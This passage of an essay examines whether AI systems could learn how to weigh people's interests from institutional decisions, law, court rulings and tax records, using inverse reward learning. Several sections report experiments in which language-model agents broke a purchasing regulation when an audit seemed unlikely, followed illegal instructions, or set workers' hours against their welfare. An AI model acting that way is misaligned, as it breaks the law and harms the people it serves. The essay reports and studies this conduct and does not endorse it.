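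Suppose a developer had trained a system on these allocations, giving it each candidate's blood test results, age, sex and race. The system would have learned that Black candidates were ranked as if they had joined the list 1.4 years later than others with the same results. The simplest way to fit that pattern is to give Black candidates a lower weight. Nothing in the allocations would have shown that the gap came from a measurement formula and not from a view about whose life mattered more. If the developer had instead supplied only the recorded kidney function and waiting time, the system might have learned no racial difference. It would then have passed on the delay through the waiting times, and an audit of its weights would not have detected it.

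The OPTN could correct the error because it had information from outside its own allocations. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that does not use race. The OPTN's board voted on 27 June 2022 to prohibit race-based formulas, and the ban took effect a month later, according to the OPTN. The ban helped future candidates but did not restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost.

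On 5 December 2022 the board unanimously approved a way to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. The *Implementation notice* from UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, required every kidney programme to review its waiting list between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024. Programmes had to identify these candidates and apply to have their waiting time corrected.

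More than 21,000 people regained waiting time, just over a year and a half each on average, according to the American Kidney Fund's summary of a study of 181,314 kidney candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. The study associated the policy with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. It was not a randomised trial, so other changes in kidney care may account for part of the increase. Unlike the new lung weights, the kidney correction has no expiry date, and The Alliance, an American organ donation group, notes that Black candidates who registered after the 2024 deadline remain eligible.

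## The argument that AI should take law and institutions as its record of society's values

When the OPTN revised its lung and kidney rules, it treated the old weights as something to examine and, where necessary, replace. A more ambitious proposal is that AI systems should adopt the priorities that public institutions have already expressed. Its supporters mostly have law in mind, but the same reasoning would cover tax schedules and aid programmes:

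1. An AI system whose actions help some people and harm others has to weigh their interests somehow.
2. The companies that build such systems have no authority to choose the weights for everyone else.
3. Legislatures, courts and agencies have more authority to choose them.
4. The decisions of these institutions show what weights they use.
5. So AI systems should learn their weights from those decisions.

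### Nay's case for law

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, gave an early and full version of this argument. He thinks an AI system working for one person can rely on that person's instructions and on legal standards such as fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. But a system that serves its user more faithfully may treat everyone else worse. Nay wants the system to learn how to treat other people from public law, which he considers the most legitimate record of a society's values.

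He prefers law to moral philosophy because philosophers disagree about which theory is right, have no accepted way to test theories, and have no procedure by which the public could revise them. Courts settle disputes about what the law requires, and legislatures amend it as opinion changes. The wish to avoid liability also gives companies a commercial reason to build systems that follow the law.

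Statutes differ in what they show about a society's values. A ban on employment discrimination against gay and transgender workers suggests widespread disapproval of it. A ban on using a phone while driving shows how lawmakers weigh convenience against the risk of a crash. A rule about which side of the road to drive on sets no priority between people, so a system that learned values from statutes would have to recognise that this rule doesn't contain any.

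Following the legal scholar Richard McAdams, Nay likens legislation to a collection of opinion polls. Legislators who misjudge the public may lose their seats, so a statute reflects their best estimate of what people want. In a footnote, Nay suggests treating the drafting, passage and amendment of a statute as a series of decisions from which an AI system could learn citizens' "implicit reward functions", meaning their unstated priorities. This suggestion is the part of his proposal closest to the inverse-optimum method.

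The comparison with polls seems too optimistic. Voters can punish legislators only for decisions they notice, and few Americans could have said how much the tariffs of 2017 favoured the apparel industry. Even the top rate of income tax, which voters do notice, may not reflect what they want. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held power in the past. He wants researchers to estimate how far it expresses the views of historically marginalised groups, but leaves the method to future work.

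### Who has authority over the weights

It is hard to deny that AI systems have to weigh people's interests. Even if a developer instead gives a system a fixed rule, such as never revealing a patient's records, whoever wrote the rule had to decide that privacy mattered more than the benefits of disclosure.

The claim that developers lack authority is more debatable. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that companies write the principles for their own systems, often with little public input or scrutiny. Yet a company doesn't need authority over society to decide how its product behaves, any more than a newspaper does to choose its stories. The objection is more convincing when people can't avoid the system. For example, someone whose bank uses AI to assess loans never agreed to the developer's priorities.

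Deferring to law also leaves the developer with many choices, some of which Kolt and colleagues list. The law could be that of the country where the developer is based, where the servers are, or where the affected people live. The developer also has to choose which areas of law to include and whether the system should interpret them by their wording or their purpose. Someone has to make such decisions before the system learns anything, as Baum argued about social choice in general.

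Public institutions do have a better claim to settle conflicts between citizens. In a working democracy, people can vote legislators out, comment on proposed regulations and appeal to a higher court. But this authority covers only what an institution decided. Congress voted on tax rates, not on the weights that Lockwood and Weinzierl later calculated from them. If a hospital used those weights to rank patients, a patient who objected would have no statute to challenge or vote to reverse.

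If authority is the reason for deferring to institutions, a new decision by the institution should also count for more than an inference from its old ones. The OPTN, for example, voted for new weights rather than keeping those implied by its old lung rankings. A developer working for a public body can often ask the body to set the weights itself, and would then need to infer them from past decisions only when nobody with authority will answer.

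Kolt and colleagues also point out that AI systems are starting to help write legislation and court opinions. An AI system that learned from those texts would partly be learning from other AI systems, and the law would lose some of the human authorship that made it worth deferring to.

### From what was decided to what ought to be

Decisions reveal an institution's weights only under strong assumptions, as the cases of PROGRESA and blood type O showed. But even if an analyst recovered the weights perfectly, they would only describe how the institution decided in the past. If a government has counted a gain to one group twice as much as the same gain to another, it doesn't follow from that fact alone that an AI system should do the same, because that is a moral claim. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, no set of statements about what is the case implies a statement about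 what ought to be, unless a moral premise connects them.

The argument might rest on the premise that people ought to obey legitimate institutions even when they disagree with them. This is a good reason to pay a tax or respect a court order, but it doesn't require anyone to share the legislature's priorities. A driver who must keep to the speed limit can still weigh time against safety differently from Parliament when buying tyres. The premise therefore supports building AI systems that follow the law, but gives little support to building ones that apply the law's implicit weights to new questions.

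Another argument is that institutions probably weigh people's interests about right, because their decisions draw on the knowledge of many people and have survived criticism. This is plausible where the people affected took part in the decisions and could complain about mistakes, but least plausible where they had no say. The selectors at St George's were experienced but still marked down women and applicants with non-European names.

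The most promising premise is that, because people disagree about the right weights, it may be fairest to use those that came out of a procedure in which everyone could take part. Nay suggests something like this when he quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a democracy's public idea of justice should not depend on contested philosophical doctrines. The premise doesn't require the institutions to have been right, but it excludes decisions made when some people couldn't take part. That is much of the historical record, including everything legislatures did before women could vote. The premise also gives past decisions no special status if a fair procedure is available now.

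Supporters of legal alignment accept that law can't be the only standard. Kolt and colleagues write that a well-aligned system clearly would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. Letting a system disobey any law it considers unjust gives it the kind of discretion that the argument was meant to deny developers, but a system that always obeys will help enforce unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues discuss international human rights law as a possible guide but don't claim that it settles the matter.

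They describe law as necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. This claim is more modest than that of Nay, who wanted law to be the core framework and ethics a secondary one. It is also easier to defend, because someone can think AI systems should obey the law without thinking that the law weighs people's interests correctly.

### Outcomes, reasons and obedience

Suppose a transit agency uses an AI system to help decide which of two bus routes to close. One carries 900 commuters, who would each lose ten minutes a day. The other carries 30 wheelchair users who have no other way to travel.

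The developer of a system that learned from outcomes would collect past closures, estimate how much each had harmed passengers, and calculate the weights those decisions implied. If agencies had usually closed routes like the smaller one, the system would give little weight to a disabled passenger's journey. A system that learned from reasons would use what courts and legislatures wrote. It might find rulings that treat access to transport as a condition of taking part in public life and apply that principle to the new case. A system that only obeyed current law would check whether disability law forbids the closure or requires a substitute service. If the law did neither, the system would need some other basis for choosing.

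Kolt and colleagues divide legal alignment into three lines of research. The first aims to make AI systems comply with the content of law. The second would have them use legal methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, when their instructions are unclear. The third borrows legal structures, such as the rules on what an employee may do in an employer's name. Most of this research rests on trust in institutions, as the inverse-optimum method does, but none of the three lines uses that method's technique of fitting welfare weights to outcomes.

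Written reasons can prevent some of the mistakes of looking only at outcomes. A court that dismisses a claim for being a week late has not judged the claimant's interests, and its opinion will show that. An analyst who had drawn the wrong conclusion from the rankings alone would likewise see the mistake after reading the OPTN's published reasons for raising the weight on distance. Kolt and colleagues add that officials who have to give reasons are easier to oversee.

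But officials don't always give their real reasons. A planning board that wants to keep poor families out can say it rejected a housing project because of traffic. Legislators may support the same bill for incompatible reasons, or not explain why they chose one tax rate over another. Outcomes are a useful check on stated reasons. If a board objects to traffic only when the proposed housing is cheap, it probably has another motive.

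### Plessy and Brown

The difference between counting decisions and understanding their legal force is clearest when a court reverses itself. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The majority held that separation did not imply inferiority, and that if Black people thought it did, that was their own interpretation. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. It found that separating Black children from others gave them a sense of inferiority that could do lasting harm, and rejected anything in *Plessy* to the contrary. Later rulings extended the result to buses, parks and other public facilities.

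In American law, *Brown* replaced the principle behind *Plessy*, so a lawyer who looks up *Plessy* today finds it marked as overruled, and no court would rely on it. An algorithm that only counts outcomes has no such marker. Suppose its training data contain 24 rulings that upheld segregation and 6 later ones that struck it down. It will estimate an 80 per cent chance that a court would uphold segregation, and it would need 19 more rulings against segregation before the estimate fell below half. If it fits a single set of welfare weights to the whole record, it will give Black citizens more weight than *Plessy* did and less than *Brown* did.

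Giving recent decisions more weight would help in this case. Nay suggests that newer legislation might better reflect current public attitudes, though he leaves open how to weight laws of different ages. However, a decision's age is a poor guide to whether it still stands. Courts still apply some precedents from the early nineteenth century, while a higher court may reverse a ruling within months. An AI learning from court decisions needs to know which court made each one and how later courts treated it.

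The reasons in the two cases contain information that the outcomes lack. *Brown* rejected the claim that separation was harmless, so its reasoning bears on any policy that separates people in a way that marks some as inferior. In *Plessy*, Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the Constitution was colour-blind. His opinion is only one losing vote in a count of outcomes, but a system that learned from reasons could at least have found the argument against segregation in the record of 1896.

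An AI system could not have learned from the law of that time that Harlan was right, because *Plessy* was not marked as overruled for 58 years. A system that obeyed American law in 1950 would have helped run segregated railways and schools, and one that gave the most weight to the Supreme Court's reasoning would have had an authoritative justification for helping. Law's ability to correct itself is an advantage over a fixed set of learned weights, but it protects people only after the correction.

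Even then, developers have to update their AI systems to reflect the correction. Kolt and colleagues point out that some ways of building law into an AI system allow faster updates after repeals and amendments than others. Changing what a model learned in training costs much more than changing its standing instructions or filters. If a developer relies on what a model learned from old judgments, the system may therefore keep applying a precedent after every court has abandoned it.

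### What experiments have found

Legal texts contain standards that a model can learn. *Pile of Law* is a large collection of legal documents that researchers assembled for training language models. *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI* reports that, in experiments with the collection, models could learn when to protect private information, which could help developers decide what to filter out of training data. The researchers did not claim that legal rules were the best possible ones.

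Most newer experiments test obedience. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants for an imaginary company. The assistants were told to keep costs down, and in the simplest version a state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. With no other instructions, ten of the twelve models always obeyed the regulation.

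Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell to 48 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 34 per cent for its Gemini 3 Flash. When the models faced identical versions of the regulation, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across models. Pressure from managers and other employees also caused many violations. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the rule appeared in the model's stated reasoning, so the models had seldom overlooked it.

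The result about fines also shows a risk in inferring weights from law. The fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it saves money on average unless an audit is certain. A legislature that bans something usually wants people to stop doing it, and uses the fine to enforce the ban. An analyst who treated the expected fine as the value the state places on cleaner suppliers would miss this and reach the same conclusion as the disobedient models. A tax on uncertified suppliers, by contrast, would have set a price for using them. The tax and the fine can be the same amount, so only the legal text distinguishes them.

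*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested eighteen leading models in ten scenarios based on European law on AI and data protection. To pass, a model had to refuse an instruction to do something illegal. The models complied with the law between 14 and 56 per cent of the time. Critics asked why a model should follow European law when nobody had told it to. This is a practical example of the question of which jurisdiction's law applies, although the scenarios were set in Europe.

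Others have built tests in which an agent has no need to break the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) uses harmless requests that an agent might still carry out illegally. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) sets three commercial tasks that an agent can complete with permitted material, but also offers unlawful alternatives. It notes that ordinary performance tests may favour an agent that infringes copyright over one that doesn't.

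These experiments give good evidence that a model can know a rule and still break it. They measure only whether a model breaks particular rules, so they provide no evidence on whether a system could learn from law how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

### Agreed norms and public votes

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI systems should maximise a weighted sum at all. They argue that people's gains often can't be compared on one scale, and that no company has an incentive to build an impartial planner for all of humanity. Such a planner would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. They propose that each kind of AI system follow norms for its role that everyone with a stake in it could agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would promote its user's interests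 but refuse to harm others directly.

One example is a chatbot that can write stories copied from copyrighted books. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy this, most may say yes, and developers who count everyone equally would then allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because respecting them requires taking their claims seriously however many readers would benefit.

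When people disagree, the argument's proponents suggest that designers could look for the norms people would accept if they bargained. Each group could run its own version of a system that hardly affects outsiders. The proponents hope the parties would at least negotiate minimum safety standards for systems that could seriously harm outsiders, though they recognise that some parties may profit at others' expense.

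This approach handles *Plessy* better than deference to law does. Black passengers could reasonably have rejected segregation in 1896, even though the Supreme Court upheld it. But somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable and what people would have agreed to, and that may again be the developer. Agreed norms may also not settle the hardest part of a decision. Residents on both sides of a city might agree that a health department should ignore race and publish its reasons, and still disagree about where the new clinic should go.

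Others would ask the public directly, by vote or through organised deliberation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) mostly argues for using social norms, economics and law as guides. But it also presents an opposing view, that the choice of a language model's aims is a political question and the vagueness of its present aims is a chance to let the people affected help decide. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, experimented in 2023 with principles drawn from public input. Direct consultation can address the question at hand and include people whom institutions have overlooked.

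Defenders of institutions reply that surveys have no authority, go out of date and depend on how the questions are worded. Lockwood and Weinzierl's experiment supports the last point, since seeing one chart changed many people's answers about taxing the rich. Nay thinks it is not remotely practical to create a council whose decisions everyone affected by AI would accept, whereas legislatures already exist and have settled procedures. A similar reply applies to hypothetical agreements, because people can argue indefinitely about what they would have agreed to, whereas anyone can read a statute.

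These are good reasons not to let a quick survey override a statute, but much weaker reasons to prefer inferred weights to a careful consultation, because nobody voted for the inferred weights either. The alternatives also overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include legal norms among the standards that AI systems should follow, and Kolt and colleagues want law to complement public deliberation. The OPTN's lung committee combined a public exercise with its own authority.

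### How developers settle conflicts now

The leading AI companies write their own rules for how their models behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. According to Kolt and colleagues, the Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on its models, and then instructions from users.

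The original version of Anthropic's constitution, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues criticise that version for containing conflicting values and giving little guidance on how to resolve the conflicts. They report that the 2026 version tries to correct this and no longer incorporates such texts, so Anthropic has moved away from using legal documents as a source of values.

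A chain of command determines whose instructions a model follows, not how much each person's interests count. It can require a chatbot to put a company's instructions before a customer's, but it doesn't set how much weight to give the customer's neighbour, who gives no instructions and may be harmed. Kolt and colleagues also note that the Model Spec illustrates a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. A health department that used such a model to choose between two clinics would still have to decide how to weigh the interests of people in the north of the city against those of people in the south.

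## Why the same decisions fit different weights

The health department could try to infer that weight from a past city council decision. The council chose plan A, with 3 units for the northern residents (group X) and none for the southern residents (group Y), over plan B, with 1 unit for X and 4 for Y. That choice implies that the council gave X more than twice as much weight as Y only if it forecast both plans correctly, the law allowed either plan, the vote decided only the clinic issue, and the council picked the plan it valued more. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

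| What actually happened | What the choice of plan A implies |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | wX > 2·wY |
| The council expected plan B to bring Y 1 unit instead of 4 | wX > 0.5·wY |
| The law did not allow plan B | Nothing |
| The south accepted plan A in exchange for a bus route worth 5 units to Y | Nothing |
| The council mistakenly picked the plan it valued less | wX < 2·wY |

A council that expected only 1 unit for Y compared 3·wX with wX + wY, so it could have given a southern unit nearly twice the weight of a northern one and still chosen plan A. In the bargain, the council chose a package worth 3 units to X and 5 to Y over plan B without the bus route. The package was better for both groups, so a council with any positive weights would have chosen it.

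The weakest assumption differs from case to case. For income taxes it is mainly the forecast, because the trilemma depends on how legislators expected taxpayers to respond. For tariffs, trade rules may have kept a government from setting the rate it wanted, and its choice may also have reflected lobbying. Dutch parties wrote their programmes partly to attract votes and coalition partners. PROGRESA's analysts needed an exclusion restriction to separate how much a household counted from how much it gained, and even then the sign of the weight on indigenous households depended on the scale used for consumption. In Pardeshi and colleagues' work, a dislike of inequality can be mistaken for favouritism.

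More decisions help with only some of these problems. A council that always underestimates what the south would gain may leave exactly the same record as one that cares little about the south. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that no amount of data can fix this. Suppose two situations produce identical records but call for different actions. A procedure that has only the records must choose each action equally often in both situations. If it picks the right action for one 70 per cent of the time, it can pick the right action for the other at most 30 per cent of the time. So it is wrong at least half the time in at least one situation, however long the record is. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for ratings of paired options, which can't separate what people want from what they noticed or which option they pick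 by default. Councillors who skim their papers and follow the officials' recommendation would cause the same difficulty.

An analyst can learn from some kinds of mistake. A council that never errs shows only which plan it prefers, while one that errs more often when little is at stake also shows how much it thinks is at stake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds this contrast among decision makers who are still learning. If the analyst knows only that their average performance approaches the best possible, the analyst can learn only which option they prefer in each situation. If their mistakes follow the pattern that the freeway model assumes, the analyst can also limit the error in the estimated preferences.

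### The missing unit of wellbeing

Even a perfect record of a council that made no mistakes would leave the weights undetermined until somebody fixed a unit of wellbeing. In the council's weighted total, double every number for X's wellbeing and halve X's weight:

(wX/2)·(2·uX) + wY·uY = wX·uX + wY·uY

Every plan keeps its old total, so every choice stays the same, and this holds for any positive number in place of 2. Two of the council's decisions put the ratio of wX to wY between 2 and 5. If an analyst measures X's gains in units a tenth as large, the same decisions put the ratio between 0.2 and 0.5, so the council now seems to favour Y.

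Rescaling is harmless for a single person because it doesn't change what that person prefers. With two people, a weight has no meaning until someone specifies how a unit for one compares with a unit for the other, and no one can infer that comparison from the choices alone. The analyst could still use the council's record to predict its next clinic vote, but only by keeping the old units.

Health economists fix the unit by convention. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) describes the quality-adjusted life year, a scale that puts death at 0 and perfect health at 1, and treats a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 as worth the same as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The end points are the same for everybody, so a year of perfect health counts equally whoever lives it. Nobody could confirm or refute this assumption from a hospital's decisions. Someone who disagrees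 on moral grounds, thinking that a healthy year benefits one patient more than another, will infer different weights from the same decisions.

Manski and Mullahy also study a rule that doesn't add up gains. It ranks policies by the wellbeing of the person at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the median or the tenth percentile. Using the rule requires knowing who is better off than whom, but not by how much. That still requires some common measure, because finding the median person means comparing different people's levels of wellbeing.

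### Aims and mistakes

The last row of the clinic table, in which the council simply erred, is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete account of what the person does in every situation:

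p(R) = π

By the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. This holds even when the analyst knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any archive contains.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behaviour whatever. The table applies them to the council.

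| Reward function | Planner | What it means for the council |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the policy regardless | It wants nothing and acts from habit |
| 1 for whatever the council does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest score | It wants only to do exactly what it does |
| −1 for whatever the council does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest score | It hates every decision it makes |

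These explanations look contrived, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward function generates the council's policy, so the explanation's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three explanations in the table need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be.

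We also can't distinguish an aim from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. If we reverse the sign of every score in the most plausible explanation of the council's decisions, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. So the hypothesis that the council tries to help residents and mostly succeeds is about as simple as the hypothesis that it tries to harm them and mostly fails. Which one is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language.

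Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this part only as a conjecture. However, an account of the council's real aims and biases could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate its behaviour, in which case Occam's razor would favour it. Similarly, physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics just because someone could always write down a "law" that lists everything that happens.

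The objection weakens the conjecture, but not the result about opposite aims. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because rival physical laws usually predict different results for some experiment that nobody has yet run. These explanations predict the same decisions by the council in every possible situation, so no test of its behaviour could distinguish them.

Predicting the council's next decision doesn't require knowing which explanation is right, but the explanations can lead to different choices when an AI system has to pursue the council's aims better than the council did, or in conditions the council never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where economists had to estimate preferences for this reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data could not show directly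 what a lower tax would do. The economists estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to predict that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would benefit most Danes. Rawat and Rust point out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so such a prediction depends on assumptions about how people choose.

People make such assumptions about one another all the time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Nobody infers that the student wanted to lose sleep and fail. Shah and colleagues accept the theorem and ask how much extra knowledge an analyst would need to infer an agent's aims despite it. In simulations of biased agents navigating a grid, they assumed that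 an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that it does nearly as well as it could, or that the analyst already knows its aims in some tasks. Learning an agent's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network used to model the agent's planner was inaccurate, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Using tasks where the aims are already known is a promising approach for institutions, because some of their decisions don't depend on how they weigh different groups' interests. If two clinic sites would serve the same northern residents and one would help them more, any positive weight on those residents' interests favours that site. A council that regularly picked the worse site must be forecasting badly or pursuing some other aim. The analyst could then allow for that bad forecasting or other aim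 when studying decisions where north and south compete.

Some evidence also suggests that the assumptions needn't be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of how people behave led to only small errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more cautious in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong, and think no simple model can fully capture how preferences lead to behaviour. An analyst can therefore hope to infer approximately correct weights, but only with an approximately correct account of how the institution makes mistakes.

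### A test on New York judges

With one further assumption, an analyst can at least check whether *any* preferences would explain an institution's decisions without assuming that it made mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops such a test for people who make decisions based on predictions. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies it to judges who released or detained defendants before trial based on whether they expected the defendants to return to court. The data cover 243,118 cases heard by the 25 busiest judges from November 2008 to November 2013.

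A judge with accurate beliefs should release defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold and detain the rest. This holds whether the judge is strict or lenient, and even if the judge knows things about defendants that the records leave out. The threshold may vary with characteristics the judge cares about for their own sake, such as age. If an analyst takes defendants who are alike in those characteristics and groups them by predicted risk, the released defendants in every group should fail to appear at a rate no higher than the threshold, and the detained defendants should have a risk no lower than it.

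Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so Rambachan and Ludwig use the decisions of more lenient judges to calculate an upper limit on how many would have failed to appear. This works because courts in New York assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose that out of 100 defendants in the safest tenth, lenient judges release 95, and 7 of those fail to appear. Even if the other 5 would all have failed to appear, the total can't exceed 12. A stricter judge releases 60 out of 100 similar defendants, and 4 of them fail to appear. At most 8 of the 40 detained would have failed to appear, which is 20 per cent. If the same judge also releases people from the riskiest tenth, and 30 per cent of those fail to appear, the judge's threshold for detention would have to be both at least 30 per cent and at most 20 per cent, so no preferences combined with accurate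 beliefs can explain the decisions.

Between 5 and 8 of the 25 judges (20 to 32 per cent) failed the test, depending on which characteristics Rambachan and Ludwig allowed to affect the judges' preferences. Without their correction for testing many judges at once, 12 to 14 would have failed. The highest figure comes from letting preferences depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. More flexible preferences should make the test easier to pass, so this figure probably reflects the different risk groups used in that version. The judges who failed typically treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. An analyst who fitted weights to their decisions would mistake this for leniency towards dangerous defendants and harshness towards safe ones.

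The further assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that some recorded characteristics affect the risk but not the judge's preferences. It is needed for the same reason as in the PROGRESA study. If the assumption is wrong, a judge who fails the test may have a preference that the analyst excluded. For example, judges might be reluctant to detain parents of small children, who might also be more likely to miss a court date. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions of the assumption, so their finding of real mistakes is fairly convincing, though not proven.

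Passing the test shows only that at least one set of preferences fits a judge's decisions. Many sets may fit, so the test doesn't reveal which one the judge has. Few institutions could be tested this way, since it takes thousands of similar cases and something close to random assignment.

### When AI agents choose how much people earn

Inferring welfare weights from taxes also requires assumptions about the taxpayers' own choices, and AI agents may soon make those assumptions less reliable. The standard method assumes that people decide for themselves how much to earn. Someone who has chosen their hours well hardly cares about working slightly more or less, so when a tax change slightly shifts their earnings, economists can ignore the effect of that shift on their wellbeing. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when an AI agent, such as a work platform's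 assistant, chooses the hours and may have aims other than the worker's interests. If the agent makes people work more than is good for them, a tax increase that reduces their hours has a benefit that the standard method leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues add a term for this to the condition for the best tax schedule. Applied to the earlier formula for top incomes, their condition gives

g = 1 − a·e·(t + χ)/(1 − t)

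where χ is the value to the taxpayer of earning one more dollar, after counting the tax and the effort, in dollars of public money. It is zero for people who choose well for themselves, negative for people whose agents overwork them, and positive for people whose agents find them too little work. With the American figures used before (a = 1.5, t = 42.5 per cent, e = 0.25), the weight on top earners is 0.72 if χ is zero. With invented values of −0.10 and 0.10 for χ, it is 0.79 and 0.66. An analyst who ignored the agents would report 0.72 every time.

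Tax records wouldn't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues construct two economies with the same workers, tax schedule, distribution of incomes and responses to taxes. In one, the least productive workers have the lowest incomes. In the other, the agents have made them swap incomes with the most productive workers, who now earn very little with hardly any effort. A tax change that slightly reduces low incomes relieves a struggling worker in the first economy, but in the second it takes earnings from someone who could easily have worked more. People with the same income can also have very different levels of wellbeing, which is another reason the weights officials base on income may be wrong.

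Zhang and colleagues had five AI models choose weekly hours for imaginary workers. When told to follow a score for the worker's welfare, the models picked the best option in all 450 runs. The researchers then added an aim that favoured completed work and ran each model 720 times. Claude still picked the best option for the worker 711 times. GPT-mini chose longer hours 196 times and shorter hours 11 times, while GLM chose longer hours 20 times and shorter hours 65 times. These were recommendations in an artificial problem, and a real worker could refuse them. But because the models erred in different directions, an analyst couldn't correct the weights without knowing which agents people used and what those agents aimed at.

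### Narrowing the range

Manski and Mullahy doubt that economists can learn much more about people's preferences from their actual choices. A choice shows only that the chooser liked the chosen option at least as much as the others available. To produce a single estimate for a whole population, economists need assumptions that Manski and Mullahy consider unrealistically strong, and believable assumptions usually leave a wide range of possible estimates. They would rather ask people to choose between hypothetical options, because researchers can then pose any comparison without waiting for it to arise. They warn that such surveys often leave out information that people would have in a real decision, so people's answers may differ from what they would actually do.

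These doubts concern individuals, but in one respect they apply more strongly to a council, because it makes fewer choices than a population of consumers. Unlike most consumers, however, councils often record what they expected and why they acted. A forecast written before the clinic vote would show whether the council expected plan B to bring the south 4 units or 1. Legal advice would show whether it could have chosen plan B, and the bus route might appear in the minutes. Stated reasons can be dishonest, but a document written before the vote is harder to tailor to the outcome than a later explanation.

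Some experiments can also help separate the weights from officials' forecasts. A randomised trial like PROGRESA's shows how much people gained, but not how much officials expected them to gain. A researcher could instead show the councillors invented plans that state the gains, so that their forecasts no longer matter, and vary the numbers until their choice changes. However, the councillors might be more generous to the south in these hypothetical choices than in a real vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that analysts need choices from additional environments, or further assumptions, to narrow down the rewards behind observed behaviour. For choices that people delegate to AI agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the agents' logs with surveys of how many hours people want to work.

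If several explanations remain credible, the analyst should report all the weights that fit at least one of them. For example, if the council may have expected plan B to bring the south only 1 unit, the range for the ratio of wX to wY widens from 2–5 to 0.5–5. The table shows what an AI system could then decide about four new plans.

| Effect of the new plan | Ratio between 2 and 5 | Ratio between 0.5 and 5 |
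|---|---|---|
| X gains 3, Y loses 1 | Accept | Accept |
| X gains 1, Y loses 1 | Accept | Not settled |
| X gains 1, Y loses 3 | Not settled | Not settled |
| X gains 1, Y loses 6 | Reject | Reject |

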